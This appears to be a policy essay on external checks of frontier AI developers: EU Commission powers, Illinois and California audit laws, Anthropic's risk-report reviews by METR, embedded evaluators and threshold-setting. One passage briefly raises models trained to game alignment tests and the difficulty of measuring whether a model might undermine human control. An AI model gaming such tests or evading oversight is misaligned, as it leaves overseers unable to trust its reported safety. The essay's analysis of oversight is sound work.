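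Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from a provider and, if that isn't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a provider that refuses access, so it depends less on a company's goodwill than METR does. It still needs people who can run and interpret difficult tests, and a company's own staff will usually know the model better. These powers are new, and their value will depend on whether the Commission is willing to reject a large company's analysis.

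### Checking compliance and checking the risk

An auditor can check whether a company followed its policy or whether the policy keeps the risk low. These checks are easy to confuse because both can end in a report that the company passed.

Anthropic's survey of 16 staff members shows the difference between checking whether a company followed its policy and judging the policy itself. Suppose the policy had been to run such a survey and treat the risk as very low if nobody put the chance of a dangerous capability at 50% or more. An auditor checking compliance would ask for the answers and should notice that one person never gave one. But if all 16 had answered "less than 50%", the company would have passed, even if they thought the chance was 40%. Only an auditor who judged the policy itself would object that 40% is far too high for a rating of "very low".

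Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. This is accurate, but the auditor mainly verifies compliance. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the framework section of the law, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls.

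An Illinois auditor has one way to examine the risk itself, because the section the auditor checks also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, the ban requires the auditor to consider whether a published rating of "very low" was misleading, which is hard to do without looking at the evidence. An auditor who wanted to keep a client could interpret the duty much more narrowly, and the good-faith exception would make this easy to defend.

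Compliance audits are still worth having, because even a good policy achieves nothing if nobody follows it. A competent auditor who compared a company's description of its safeguards with the actual settings might find a failure like the classifiers that didn't run for eleven months.

Meeting these legal requirements doesn't show that the risk is low. METR based its template mainly on the European Code and partly on the California law. It warns that the template may not fully comply with either, and says it doesn't believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". METR knows these rules well, and evidently thinks that a developer could largely follow them and still be too dangerous.

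### Anthropic's two kinds of review

Under its policy, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to assess whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The policy states that this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

External reviews of risk reports are more ambitious. The reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, whether its key claims are right and whether Anthropic's redactions are reasonable, and also recommends ways to reduce the risk. The reviewer sees almost everything, because Anthropic may withhold information only when it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights.

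Anthropic has to complete such a review only if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research. The redaction condition makes some sense, because outsiders can assess an unredacted report themselves. But nobody is required to, and most outsiders lack METR's experience and time.

Before November, Anthropic hadn't concluded that any model crossed the threshold, so it was not required to let METR review parts of its February and August reports. It did so anyway, which reflects well on Anthropic, but the public has some of its best information about the company only because Anthropic chose to allow the reviews.

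It is unclear whether the next report will require a review. On 9 November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 didn't meet the threshold, but the next day it announced that the company had met it, partly because of models it expects to build. Anthropic could argue that a report covering only existing models needs no review, because none of them crosses the threshold. That would be strange, since the review is meant to have outsiders check the company's reasoning when the danger is greatest.

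Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a public or private review of all or part of any risk report. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and the Trust must approve them. They must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic also rules out teams that couldn't survive without work from it and its peers. The Illinois law has no equivalent rule. An auditor whose only clients were four developers paying equal fees could still qualify under that law, even though losing one client would cut its income by a quarter.

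A critical external review could arrive after Anthropic has made its decisions. The company would like the review to finish before its board and the Trust consider the report, but doesn't yet require this. It asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. METR took about nine weeks to review a five-page section in the spring, although it may have been able to work faster.

None of this is legally binding. The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, which can't veto changes. METR's reviews also aren't yet full external reviews of a risk report, because they leave out chemical and biological weapons.

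### The promises of September

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can observe what it does. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could notice a model that a company uses internally for months before it publishes anything. They could also ask about what a risk report leaves out, which is how METR found an error in Anthropic's pilot report.

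On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face political embarrassment but no fine.

METR, which spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data, is the closest public example so far of an embedded evaluator. Its work shows that a company can give outsiders extensive access and still keep much of what they find from the public. A pledge to admit evaluators is therefore much more useful if it also specifies what they may publish and who can remove them.

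Anthropic and OpenAI have their own reasons to support outside checks. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appear to want to set the terms for their own safety protocols, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic responded that it had been calling for regulation for several years. These motives are a good reason not to let the companies design outside checks alone, though they don't make such checks a bad idea.

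The U.S. government evaluates some models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers submit their models voluntarily, so the agency has much less power over them than the European Commission does.

### Should outsiders set the thresholds?

If a regulator set the thresholds, a company couldn't choose one to suit its latest model, and careful companies wouldn't be at a disadvantage against careless competitors. Cotra thinks keeping the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally.

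There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but Cotra notes that it's hard to tell whether their training just taught the models to game those tests. If a law required a score of 90%, every developer would soon reach it, and the public might be no safer.

The three state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that could go out of date. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after two years a developer could match a model just above the threshold with a ninth as many operations, and the laws wouldn't cover the new model. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, taking into account whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature would still have to act on the recommendation.

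Capability thresholds would be even harder to write into law. Anthropic's threshold for automated research had three wordings in less than five months, and some of the changes were improvements. A legislature could hardly have amended a law that quickly. The best compromise is probably for developers to keep writing the thresholds and a regulator to approve them and any changes. Developers could then correct a bad threshold quickly, but they would have to convince someone who isn't trying to release a model.

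The shortage of auditors is a more immediate problem. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, and many of those experts work for the developers. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing risk reports. If few auditors qualify in 2028, developers may have little choice, or may prefer whichever is easiest to satisfy. Audits that check only compliance need less scientific expertise, so they will probably become common first.

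Publishing more evidence would help with both problems. Cotra points out that developers learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Current documents are often too vague for another company to copy a method and test whether it works. A law could require more detail about tests and safeguards without first deciding which threshold is right, and the disclosures would give future regulators evidence on which to base a standard.

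The state laws may not last in their present form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Trump has dismissed the need for new AI regulation, but Crowell & Moring report that concern about AI helped produce large majorities in Congress that promise federal legislation. A federal law could give a regulator the power to reject a developer's thresholds, or it could replace the state laws with weaker rules.
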